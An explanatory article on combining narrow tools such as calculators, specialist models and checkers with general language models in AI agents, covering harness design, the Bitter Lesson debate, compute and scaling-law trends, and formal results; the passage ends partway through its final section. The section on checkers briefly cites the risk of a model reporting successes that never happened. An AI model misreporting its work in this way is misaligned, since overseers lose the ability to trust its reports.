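# Combining narrow domain tools with general-purpose approaches in AI agents

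## What is being combined, and in what ways

An AI agent is a computer system that works through a task in several steps, choosing each step based on the result of the previous one. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network trained on a very broad body of text that can attempt tax questions, chemistry problems or programming tasks without being adapted to each one. Engineers also still build systems that do a single job, such as calculators, chess engines, proof checkers that test a mathematical argument line by line, neural networks that predict the shape of a protein, and car software that checks whether a planned path would hit something. An agent's designer can give part of the work to one of these systems or leave all of it to the general model.

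The choice of whether to combine narrow tools with a general model comes up in science, medicine, finance, transport and consumer electronics. It has to be revisited because general models keep improving as their developers spend more on computing power and data. People disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use "tool", "combine" and "need" to mean different things.

### The parts of an agent

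A narrow tool, or specialist, is a program or model built for one domain or task. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a language model's tool as a function in a program outside the model, which the model uses by writing the call and its inputs. The function may run ordinary code or another neural network. Narrowness depends on a tool's scope, not its size, so a calculator and a DNA model both count as narrow tools.

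A general-purpose model is trained on broad data and can attempt tasks in many domains. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a model, on its own, has no memory from one call to the next and no means of acting. An agent puts the model in a loop in which it acts, observes the result and decides what to do next. The model inside the agent is called the backbone, and the software around it is called the harness. The harness runs the loop, passes on tool calls and manages the context, which is the text the backbone receives at each step.

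*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that the field has no single definition of "scaffold" or "harness", though some authors reserve "scaffold" for what developers assemble before a run and "harness" for what executes it. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) proposes a stricter definition of a harness with four conditions: a loop, an interface to tools, active management of the context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions, such as a limit or a verification step in ordinary code. If one accepts the fourth condition, every agent already contains some hand-written code, and the open question is how much of it should be specific to a domain.

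### One pass through the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to multiply 4,827 by 6,153, and the harness gives the backbone one tool, which runs a line of Python.

1. The harness assembles the context: its standing instructions, the user's question, and a description of the tool with the form its input must take.
2. The backbone processes this text and outputs either an answer or a tool call. Here it outputs a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and supplies the line `print(4827 * 6153)`.
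3. The harness takes the line out of the request and runs it. The backbone itself runs nothing, a point on which Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer's guide to its Claude models, is explicit.
4. The harness adds the result, 29700531, to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the backbone.
5. The backbone outputs a sentence containing the product and no further request. The loop ends, and the harness delivers the sentence to the user.

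In a longer task the middle steps repeat, perhaps hundreds of times. On every round, the harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks whether the accumulated text has passed a set length and, if so, condenses it before calling the backbone again.

The multiplication in step 3 is exact, but the backbone may still copy a digit wrongly into the call, or skip the call and write its own product. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tests the decision to call or skip the tool on problems that differ mainly in the size of the numbers, from 20 + 20 to products of factors in the billions. Calling the tool every time is not the right policy either. Each call adds at least one round trip, and Anthropic advises against calling a tool when the round trip takes longer than the work itself.

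### Five forms of combination, and replacement

Calling a tool is only one way of putting narrow and general systems together. The table sets out five, each with an example.

| Form | Example | Where the narrow part is when the system runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | An agent sends a DNA sequence to a genomics model and reads back a prediction. | In a separate program |
| Fine-tuning | A developer trains a general language model further on radiology reports. | In the weights of the general model |
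| Distillation | Developers train several specialists, then train one model to reproduce what each does best. | In the weights of the one model; the specialists serve only during training |
| Joint training with readable intermediate outputs | A driving system learns as a whole from camera images, but one part still outputs a map of nearby vehicles. | In a distinct part of a jointly trained system |
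| Checker | A program blocks any order above a fixed size, whatever trade the model has proposed. | In a separate program around the model |

Fine-tuning builds domain skill into the general model but may weaken its other skills. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained a small set of added weights to make a language model do arithmetic. A preliminary version barely changed how well the model predicted plain text but lowered its score on an instruction-following test by 16.4 points. The eventual remedy was to make the added weights switchable, so that turning them off restores the original model bit for bit.

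Distillation often starts from fine-tuned specialists. *IronLLM* (2026) trains copies of one general model in separate domains, using examples or rewards, and then uses the copies as teachers. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) does the same with five specialists, including one each for scientific reasoning, reading documents and charts, and operating screen interfaces. Each leads in its own domain and trails in the others. Because all five come from one base model and share its vocabulary, a single student model can learn from them token by token (a token is a word or word fragment, the unit these models read and write). The student has no separate document-reading component that an engineer could remove and test.

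Joint training is a compromise between two older designs. A compound system consists of separate components, learned or hand-written, with defined interfaces, so an engineer can inspect what one component passes to the next. An end-to-end system learns the whole path from raw input to final output, so errors in the output can be used to correct every stage, but the intermediate steps are hard for a person to read. Developers who want both benefits train the stages together and add a second training target, such as the true positions of other vehicles in a driving system, to keep the intermediate output meaningful. Even when a person can read this output, the later stages may not use it as that person would.

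A checker tests or blocks answers that something else produces. Checking an answer is often much easier than producing one. Finding the roots of an equation takes some work, for example, while checking a root takes one substitution. When Mohsenvand planted 200 wrong roots in an algebra program, the substitution check rejected all of them, but it could not detect whether the program had missed a root. Most checkers have a similar limitation, though they are still a stronger control than an instruction. De Macedo argues that politely telling a model not to report successes that never happened is the weakest control available.

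Real systems mix these forms. An agent may call a fine-tuned model as its tool and pass the result through a checker.

In replacement, the general-purpose model comes to do the narrow system's job itself, so no separate component remains. Unlike distillation, replacement does not require anyone to build the specialist first. In the benchmark of Wiedmann and colleagues, for example, a language model specialised for astronomy scores below the general backbone on 152 multiple-choice astronomy questions, so an agent does best not to use it. In the other three tasks, on galaxy images, DNA and RNA, the specialist alone outperforms the backbone. Two years earlier, Wang and colleagues had offered a reason for such a split. A tool that is just another language model, perhaps a smaller one, has little that the main model lacks, whereas a calculator or a database works differently and has more to add.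 Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) gives reason to expect replacement to spread as computing power grows.

### Three senses of "need"

Whether an agent needs a narrow tool can mean three things.

Some jobs are impossible without a tool. Wang and colleagues sort tools into those for perception, action and computation. A model needs the first two kinds for access to the outside world, since no amount of training will put today's weather into its weights or let it send an email by itself. People seldom disagree about that need. They disagree about tools for computation, because the general model might be able to do that work unaided.

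Without a specialized tool, a job can be too slow or too expensive for a general model. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models which write out their reasoning spent between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation, which an ordinary processor does in a fraction of a microsecond. Training can also be expensive. A developer could probably fine-tune a general model to estimate galaxy distances from images, but Wiedmann and colleagues observe that this would be costly and that specialist models for the task already exist.

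An agent may also need a domain tool because nobody can check or approve the system without it. Before relying on the system, a user, an engineer or a regulator with the power to keep a product off the market may have to establish that an output is right or that the system will stay within certain limits. A record of good answers may not be enough for them, because they want to know what will happen on the next input.

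Multiplication shows how these answers can come apart. In AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), the computer scientist Yuntian Deng reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o struggled with four-digit factors and its newer o1 with factors beyond nine digits. In October 2026 Mohsenvand gave a wider set of models 220 problems, 20 at each length, with a generous allowance for reasoning and no calculator in the set-up as described. Some of the results:

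| Correct answers out of 20 | Products, 4 digits | Products, 20 digits | Sums, 300 digits | Sums, 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 20 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, without written reasoning | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sketchpad | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The three frontier models do not, in principle, need a calculator to multiply four-digit or even twenty-digit numbers. That result depends on the backbone model and on how much working it may write out. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small models that had to answer at once, with no working, and their overall accuracy on products of up to three by four digits ranged from 25% to 61%. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) scores a product's difficulty as the total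 number of digits in its factors times the number of those digits that are not zero, and found that accuracy was often near zero once the score passed 100. Two twenty-digit factors can score up to 1,600, so the frontier models in October handled products far harder than those on which the earlier models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, often failed. A model small enough to run on a phone may still need the calculator.

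Even the best models' arithmetic is hard to verify. A model that gets 20 out of 20 answers right could still have a true error rate of almost 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Testing all 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers would take 81 billion tokens, at a thousand tokens per pair, and the next version of the model would need the test again. Errors are also hard to spot in the output. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 gave their wrong sums as finished answers in the same form as the right ones, and these differed from the correct sum in anywhere from 1 to 637 digits.

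An engineer can reason once about a narrow multiplication routine and cover every input. Sketchpad applies the same idea to a neural network. Mohsenvand fine-tuned a model of 0.8 billion parameters (the smallest in the table) to do pencil-and-paper arithmetic on a drawn sheet. At each step the network reads three cells of the sheet and outputs a result, typically a digit, a carry and the next operation. Nothing else passes between steps, so the network has only 2,446 possible inputs, and a laptop can test them all in three and a half minutes. A machine-checked proof shows that calculations of any length are exact if the network is right on every one of these inputs and the ordinary code that lays out the sheet is also right. A companion theorem shows that no finite set of tests can give a guarantee over inputs of unlimited length for models whose steps can also read earlier steps, as happens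 when a model writes out its reasoning.

So for a frontier model multiplying four-digit numbers, the answer can be "no" in principle but "yes" for anyone who must guarantee in advance that the next product will be correct. That guarantee covers only the arithmetic. In the conversational version of Sketchpad, the model turned about 7% of held-out word problems into the wrong calculation, which the certified arithmetic then carried out correctly.

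### What each kind of evidence can show

A theorem shows what follows from stated conditions. Mohsenvand's proof covers the case where each step has access to only three cells, but it doesn't establish how many useful tasks can be divided into such steps. An experiment can add or remove a single component while the rest stays fixed, but its results apply only to the backbones and tasks tested, and it takes many runs. In the experiments of Wiedmann and colleagues, about 54% of the variation in scores among genuine attempts came from repeating the same configuration. Comparisons over time, such as the multiplication results of 2024 and 2026, show how general models are changing, but developers change the data, model size and amount of reasoning all at once, so the cause stays unclear. Deployed systems show which designs remain in use, but rarely why. A company may keep a hand-written safety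 check because the model fails without it, because its lawyers insist on it, or because nobody has been willing to risk removing it.

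## The argument from growing compute and data

The best-known case for replacement is based on the growth of computing power. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviewed seventy years of AI research in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that methods that can use more and more computation eventually outperform methods built on human knowledge of a domain. Many AI researchers now treat his conclusion as a rule of thumb.

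### Sutton's premises and cases

The argument has four steps.

1. The price of a unit of computation falls exponentially. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have today's computers, but soon after a typical project ends they have far more computing power.
2. Two families of methods, search and learning, keep improving as they receive more computation. Search tries out many possibilities, such as sequences of chess moves. Learning adjusts a system to fit data or experience.
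3. Knowledge that researchers write in by hand helps at first, but the gains level off. It can then hold the system back, because it complicates the method and makes extra computation harder to use.
4. Researchers should therefore build in only general procedures for finding things out, and leave the findings to the system.

Sutton supports the third step with four cases. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by deep search on special hardware, after researchers had spent years trying to encode human understanding of the game. In Go, programs succeeded about twenty years later by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat entries that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Neural networks trained on large sets of recordings have since relied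 even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed features, such as edges, with networks that learn their own.

These are cases in which hand-built methods lost. Sutton does not count the cases in which they remained competitive, so the essay gives no success rate for either approach. He also concedes that using human knowledge and using more computation "need not run counter to each other". He thinks they tend to in practice, because researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other, and because they become attached to the approach they have invested in. These reasons concern how people work, so they leave open whether a well-designed combination could beat both.

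### Whether the argument applies to tools

The winners in all four cases were narrow systems. Deep Blue only played chess, and a speech recogniser only transcribes speech. Sutton compares building a system by hand with building it through search and learning, which has little to do with how many domains the system covers. A DNA model is narrow in scope, yet its developers trained a large network on a great deal of data, much as he recommends. Using his essay to predict that one general-purpose model will replace such specialists requires a further assumption, that a model trained on everything will learn each domain at least as well as a model that devotes all its parameters and data to that domain. The essay contains no evidence about this. Wiedmann and colleagues found that the specialist beat the general backbone on their galaxy, DNA and RNA tasks, which counts against the assumption for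 the models they tested.

The argument is weaker still against a calculator that an agent can call. The calculator is separate from the backbone, so developers can train the backbone on ten times more data without changing the calculator. If the backbone becomes good enough at multiplication, it can stop calling the calculator. No learned system could multiply more accurately, because the calculator already gives exact answers. As computation gets cheaper, the calculator also becomes cheaper to run.

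The argument applies more strongly to other tools. Hand-written rules for spotting tumours only approximate what a radiologist sees, and a network trained on enough scans may well surpass them. The argument also applies to a harness whose developer has decided in advance to send every galaxy image to one particular model. That rule is human knowledge built into the agent, and if the backbone later becomes better than that model at reading galaxy images, the rule will hold the agent back until someone deletes it. An agent that learns when a call is worthwhile avoids most of this problem, though engineers still have to spend time building and maintaining the tool.

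### Nielsen's notes: how long is the long run?

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about machine learning, examined the chess case in rough notes on the essay. Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second on custom chess chips, but it also scored positions with roughly 8,000 features, many based on expert knowledge of chess, including analysis of games that its predecessors had lost. One feature gave a rook about half the usual credit for a file blocked by a pawn if the pawn could capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's developers thought this feature was critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Sutton's first example therefore combined massive search with detailed chess knowledge.

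A defender of Sutton can answer that later programs did not need hand-made knowledge. Two decades after Deep Blue, DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess, Go and shogi from the rules alone. Nielsen accepts this but objects that Sutton says general methods win "ultimately", which could mean in five years or in a hundred. He guesses, while admitting he has no evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 computers. A developer choosing a design for the next few years is in much the same position as the Deep Blue team, and the long-run result does not settle the choice.

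AlphaZero also kept one narrow component, the exact rules of the game. A computer can use the rules to generate new games and determine who won each one, so more computing power means more training data. Few domains outside games, mathematics and programming offer anything similar.

Nielsen also gives examples where human understanding has done better than brute computation. Nobody trains a neural network to be an operating system or a pocket calculator, and better algorithms have done far more than faster chips to improve the factoring of large integers. He also quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says some problems in lattice field theory, a branch of particle physics, are almost hopeless for ordinary networks but become workable once designers build in the symmetries of the physics.

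The best answer is that these jobs can be specified exactly, whereas Sutton was writing about agents in a world too complex for anyone to write down. Nielsen thinks this comes close to defining AI as whatever hand-written methods do badly, but it fits the examples on both sides. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, whom Nielsen also quotes, makes nearly the same distinction, saying that the lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express in mathematics. On that reading, the lesson is a good guide for speech recognition but a poor one for arithmetic.

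### Brooks's reply: where the human work went

Six days after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity had only moved to other parts of the system. The image recognisers of the time were convolutional networks, which people had designed to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture. He wrote that making a network learn this from examples would take many orders of magnitude more computation. There are also proofs, in simplified settings, that built-in structure reduces the number of examples a learner needs. People also chose each network's architecture and labelled its training images. Where designers had left something out, networks could make odd mistakes. One network trained for driving mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign. Brooks thought no person would make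 this mistake, since stop signs are red and speed-limit signs are white.

The two are closer on architecture than they sound. Sutton had already written that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances, so the dispute is over how much to build in. The objection about labels has lost some force with language models, which learn mostly by predicting the next token of existing text, so the text itself provides the labels. But developers still pay people for a good deal of training data. A researcher's blog post, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), puts the revenue of two labelling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each, most of it, as far as its author can tell, from the large AI laboratories. Some of a general-purpose model's ability in medicine or law may therefore come from expert knowledge that developers bought as training examples.

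Brooks also pointed to reports that the doubling time for computation on a chip was stretching from one year to twenty, and warned that training was becoming too expensive for universities. He noted that the computers in a self-driving car drew about 2,500 watts, against 20 for a human brain. His own lesson was to compare all the resources each solution requires, including the human work hidden in it.

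### How fast computing power is growing

The slowdown Brooks expected has not reached AI training so far. The figures below on training and performance per dollar come from *Trends in AI*, a dashboard by the research institute Epoch AI, updated in November 2026. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public data on about 500 large computing clusters and estimated the growth of the leading ones between 2019 and early 2025.

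| Quantity | Growth factor per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Cost of training them | 3.5 | not given |
| Performance of the leading AI supercomputers | 2.5 | 2.4 to 2.7 |
| Number of chips in each | 1.6 | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Performance of each chip | 1.6 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Hardware cost of each supercomputer | 1.9 | 1.8 to 2.1 |
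| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 | not given |

Training computation has grown faster than the clusters partly because companies have made each training run longer. The narrow intervals cover only the error in fitting a trend. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data include 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, and they measure theoretical peak performance, which no real training run reaches.

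Sutton's first premise concerns the falling price of computation, which accounts for the smaller part of this growth. If training computation grows fivefold a year while its cost grows 3.5-fold, a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computation each year, close to the separate figure of 1.49. The rest of the growth comes from higher spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, against $433 million in all of 2023. Nielsen guessed that the price of computation might still fall a millionfold. That would take about 35 years if a dollar bought 1.49 times as much each year.

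Growth that depends on spending can slow when money or chips run short. Epoch AI expects training runs to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029, which would remove one source of growth. The leading laboratories have also been taking a rising share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI notes that once these laboratories hold most of the chips, their growth will depend on total production. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing by about 2.5 times a year. The cluster data also support Brooks's worry about universities, since companies owned about 40% of the computing power in 2019 and 80% in 2025. A small specialist model may be all that a hospital or university group can afford to train, whatever general methods can do with the largest budgets.

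### Better algorithms

Developers also learn to get more out of the same computation, though this has been measured much less well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists three similar estimates. Epoch AI found that the training computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed a factor of about 4. *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrived at about 3, but it measured the falling price of running models rather than training computation. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a much higher figure. That figure is for the computation later developers need to match a level of capability that others have already reached, and it depends on weights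 that the author calls subjective.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated the sources of gains in algorithmic efficiency, which an earlier estimate had put at a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations from a small modern language model, one at a time and together, and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same prediction accuracy. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10 in total, and those they could only estimate from other papers accounted for less than another factor of 10.

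The researchers found most of the missing improvement when they varied the scale. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data together account for 88% of the gains the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated far beyond the scales tested.

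If the experiment's results are roughly right, they give some support to Sutton's second premise, since one method's lead over another grew with computation. However, both methods are general learners, so the experiment does not compare learning with hand-built knowledge. The results also suggest that small models have gained far less from better algorithms than large ones have. Small models on phones would therefore depend on calculators and other tools for longer, except where developers can distil a large model into a small one.

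### The scaling formula

How much does a model gain from more computation? Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss that even the best possible predictor would have, because what people write is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. The 2022 fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. It is known as the Chinchilla fit, after the 70-billion-parameter model that the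 group then trained on 1.4 trillion tokens to test it.

For Chinchilla, the size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, which gives a loss of about 1.94. Ten times the data would divide the data term by 10^0.28, or about 1.9, reducing it to 0.086. Ten times the parameters would shrink the size term but leave the data term at 0.163, so even an infinitely large model trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens could not get below a loss of 1.85.

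Later work changed the constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original results from the colours of the points in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, a = 0.35 and b = 0.37. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as one of its developers confirmed, and rounding the exponents for publication had made matters worse. The old constants implied about 70 tokens of data per parameter, although the group had trained Chinchilla itself on 20. The new constants agree with 20. They also change the worked example:

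| Predicted loss | 2022 constants | 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla as trained | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Ten times the data | 1.859 | 1.931 |
| Ten times the parameters | 1.891 | 1.929 |
| Unlimited parameters, same data | 1.853 | 1.892 |

More data helps much more than a larger model with the 2022 constants, but the two help about equally with the 2024 constants. In both columns, a fixed amount of data sets a floor that no amount of computation can lower.

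The data exponent is still unsettled. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports a fit to 217 of the same training runs with b = 0.46. With that exponent, ten times the data would cut the data term by a factor of 2.9. The gaps between 0.28, 0.37 and 0.46 are several times the standard error of 0.02 that Besiroglu and colleagues calculated, so the choice of fitting method matters more here than chance variation in the runs. The form of the equation is also open to doubt. Hoffmann's group assumed that the data term does not depend on model size, while *Skaling* (2026) lets the two interact. On one large collection of training runs, the new form cut the prediction error by about two thirds for models larger than those in the fit, but it did hardly better than the old one in the most distant extrapolations. If size and data do interact, a larger model may get somewhat more out of the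 same data than the simple formula predicts.

### When data does not keep up

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers make the best use of a training budget by increasing parameters and data in equal proportion, so ten times the computation requires about 3.2 times as much of each. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a 2-trillion-parameter model on about 41 trillion tokens of text. If computation grew fivefold a year for two more years, the text required would rise to about 200 trillion tokens. Many developers use even more data than this rule suggests because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the rule only minimises the loss for a given training budget. A smaller model trained for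 longer is cheaper to run, which matters for an agent that calls the model hundreds of times per task.

The data in the formula also has to be new and relevant. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the formula for models that see each piece of text about once, and they expect their results to hold for other datasets only under that condition. Relevance matters because the loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a model can improve on average without improving in a particular field. Chinchilla beat Gopher, a model four times its size trained with about the same amount of compute, by more than 7 percentage points on a test of 57 academic and professional subjects. However, it scored lower on college mathematics, 32% to Gopher's 37%, and slightly lower in formal logic. Differences that small in a single subject may be chance, but Chinchilla plainly did not improve on Gopher in every subject.

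The supply of new, relevant data differs greatly between domains. In Go, a program can keep generating data by playing against itself. A company with cars on the road records more driving every day. A trading firm has only one market history to learn from and cannot produce more of it on demand. Where data is fixed, more computation can at best remove the size term, which was 0.08 for Chinchilla in the 2024 fit. To improve further, a developer has to find the missing information elsewhere, such as in known physical symmetries, an exact algorithm or a specialist model trained on measurements missing from the general model's data. Growth in computing power therefore favours general methods most in domains where the supply of useful data grows with it.

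## Formal results on when tools or built-in structure help

When useful data is fixed or slow to collect, a developer can still build in structure by hand or connect a tool. Several theorists have tried to calculate how much either helps. Disagreement over their proofs is mostly about whether real systems meet the conditions the proofs assume.

### Rare failures and redundant parts

*On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) concludes that end-to-end training can need exponentially more examples than training a system that engineers divide into meaningful parts, such as a vehicle detector. Both men led Mobileye, which sells modular driving systems, so they had a commercial interest in the result.

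Their argument starts with the number of examples needed to test a system. Suppose the system is allowed to fail on at most a fraction ε of its inputs. If it fails twice as often, a tester will see about one failure in every 1/(2ε) examples. With far fewer examples than that, the tester cannot tell an acceptable system from one twice as bad. Testing the whole system therefore takes a number of examples proportional to 1/ε, and they expect training it to take several orders of magnitude more.

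Now take a failure that happens only when several parts go wrong together. A car may overlook the vehicle ahead, for example, only if the camera software and the radar software both miss it. Call the separate errors z₁ to z_T. If they were fully independent, the chance of all of them together would be the product of their separate chances. The theorem allows some dependence, so that each error may be up to c times as likely as usual once the earlier ones have happened:

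P(all T errors) ≤ c^T × P(z₁) × … × P(z_T)

With three parts that each fail once in a million cases, and c = 1.1, the bound on the combined failure rate is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By a standard inequality, if none of the three parts makes an error on about 16 million labelled examples, a tester can be 95% confident that each fails less than once in a million cases. Testing the whole system for the same combined rate would take around 4 × 10¹⁷ examples. In general, if each of T parts fails with probability p, testing the parts takes about 1/p examples and testing the whole system takes about (1/p)^T, so the gap grows exponentially with the number of parts.

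This saving comes from redundancy. In a chain, where each part relies on the previous part's output, a single error can spoil the result, and the error rates add up instead of multiplying.

The independence condition is also hard to meet. Suppose all three parts fail only in a kind of fog that occurs in one in 100,000 cases, and that each fails one time in ten in that fog. Each part still fails once in a million cases, but all three fail together once in 100 million, which is billions of times more often than the bound allows. To confirm that c is 1.1, an engineer would have to measure how often the parts fail together, which takes as much data as the method was supposed to save. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua defend a related assumption by pointing out that vehicles directly ahead are close and easy to detect, while unusual ones mostly stand at the roadside. That is plausible for vehicles, but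 it is a judgement about roads that the proof assumes.

The last step of the proof adds up the failure rates of all the subsystems, plus a remainder for crashes that happen even though every subsystem worked. The proof assumes that this remainder, which includes crashes caused by a bursting tyre, is close to zero. But if the engineers forgot to build a subsystem for fallen trees, those crashes belong in the remainder too, and the engineers can only learn how common they are by driving the whole car. The theorem shows how much a good division into subsystems helps, but not whether a particular division is good.

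### The bias-variance trade-off

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz made a more general argument eight years later in *Autonomous decisions* (2024), a post on Mobileye's blog. They split a learned system's error into bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains even in the best system the design permits. Variance is the extra error from fitting chance patterns in a limited training sample. Restricting what the system can learn lowers the variance but may raise the bias.

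Whether a simple formula or a flexible one predicts better depends on the amount of data. Suppose a researcher fits both to measurements with a noise variance of 1. The simple formula has 2 parameters and a built-in error of 0.01, while the flexible one has 100 parameters and can match reality exactly. In ordinary least-squares fitting, the variance part of the error is roughly the number of parameters divided by the number of measurements.

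| Measurements | Total error, restricted formula | Total error, flexible formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.100 |
| 9,800 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

The restricted formula does better until the researcher has about 9,800 measurements, and the flexible one does better after that. If the restriction were exactly right, the restricted formula would do better at every sample size. This puts Rezende's remark about Sutton's lesson into mathematical form, because more data lets the flexible formula outperform the restricted one only when the restriction is inexact.

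In driving, the restriction is the sensing state, the blog post's term for a description of the road users, lanes and obstacles around the car. A modular system decides how to drive from this description alone, so it loses whatever the description leaves out. However, according to the post, an end-to-end network also has some bias because it must fit on the car's computer, and engineers can give a modular system a route that skips the sensing state.

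Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also expect a network to need less data if it is trained jointly to output both the sensing state and the steering commands. A rare farm vehicle appears at the roadside far more often than directly in front of the car, and a network that has to label every vehicle can learn from all those sightings.

How much data it takes to remove the remaining errors depends on how the failures are distributed. In the post's example, 1,000 kinds of rare event each cause a failure once in a billion hours of driving, which adds up to one failure per million hours. To make the system ten times safer, developers would have to fix about 900 of them. A fleet of a million cars, each driving an hour a day, would have one failure a day at first, and the post's estimate for the job is around three years. But each repair makes the next failure rarer, so the expected time is about 2,300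 days, or more than six years, even if no repair causes a new fault. If just ten kinds of event shared nine tenths of the failures equally, the same fleet would encounter all ten in about a month. According to the post, nobody knows which distribution is closer to reality.

### How much are labelled steps worth?

Researchers who train language models to reason face a similar choice. They can label each step of a solution as right or wrong (process supervision) or label only the final result (outcome supervision). In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained models to score solutions to mathematics problems and had each model choose the best of 500 solutions per problem. Models trained on step labels chose better than models trained on final-result labels at every amount of training data tested. A larger scoring model supplied the step labels in this comparison,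 so the result does not depend on human labeling.

A proof from two years later suggests that the advantage is limited. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, showed that learning from outcomes instead of steps increases the number of examples needed by at most a polynomial factor (a fixed power of the number of steps). Their main condition is that the training data cover the situations the learned system will get into. They also proved that a developer who can try out continuations, or who has a program that checks answers, can score a step by how much it changes the expected result, without anyone labeling steps by hand.

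According to *The Deterministic Horizon*, a 2026 thesis, a learner that sees only the final answer needs about n/ln n times as many examples for a chain of n steps, because it has to work out which step went wrong. The factor is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The thesis also reports measuring the 6.7, and treats its result as compatible with the polynomial bound.

This weakens the wider claim that training without intermediate steps takes exponentially more data, but it doesn't refute the 2016 theorem, which concerned proving that redundant parts almost never fail together. A developer who can create mathematics problems by computer can easily generate 6.7 times as many, but a hospital may not find 6.7 times as many patients. The coverage condition is also hard to meet for rare dangers, such as near-collisions.

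A model may sometimes learn to follow the steps of a solution without step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that reads a solution, writes its thoughts and judges whether the solution succeeds. If the judgements are accurate, the model cannot guess them from superficial features, and the correctness of the steps largely determines the outcome, then the written thoughts must contain information about the steps. This guarantee is modest because a yes-or-no judgement carries at most one bit, while locating one faulty step among twenty takes more than four.

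### What a code interpreter adds

The support of a language model is the set of texts it has some chance of producing. An earlier theorem states that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, can make texts in this set more or less likely but cannot add new ones. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, argue that giving the model a tool does add new texts. They count only texts whose probability is above a small threshold, since a language model usually gives almost any text some tiny chance.

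Their proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary box that answers each new question with m random bits and gives the same answer if the question is repeated. Suppose two copies of a model are identical except that only one can consult the box. That copy gets the answer in one call, while the other has to guess and has a 2^−m chance of being right, which is about one in a million for 20 bits and one in 10⁷⁷ for 256. If m is large enough, the probability of the correct solution falls below the threshold for the model without the tool.

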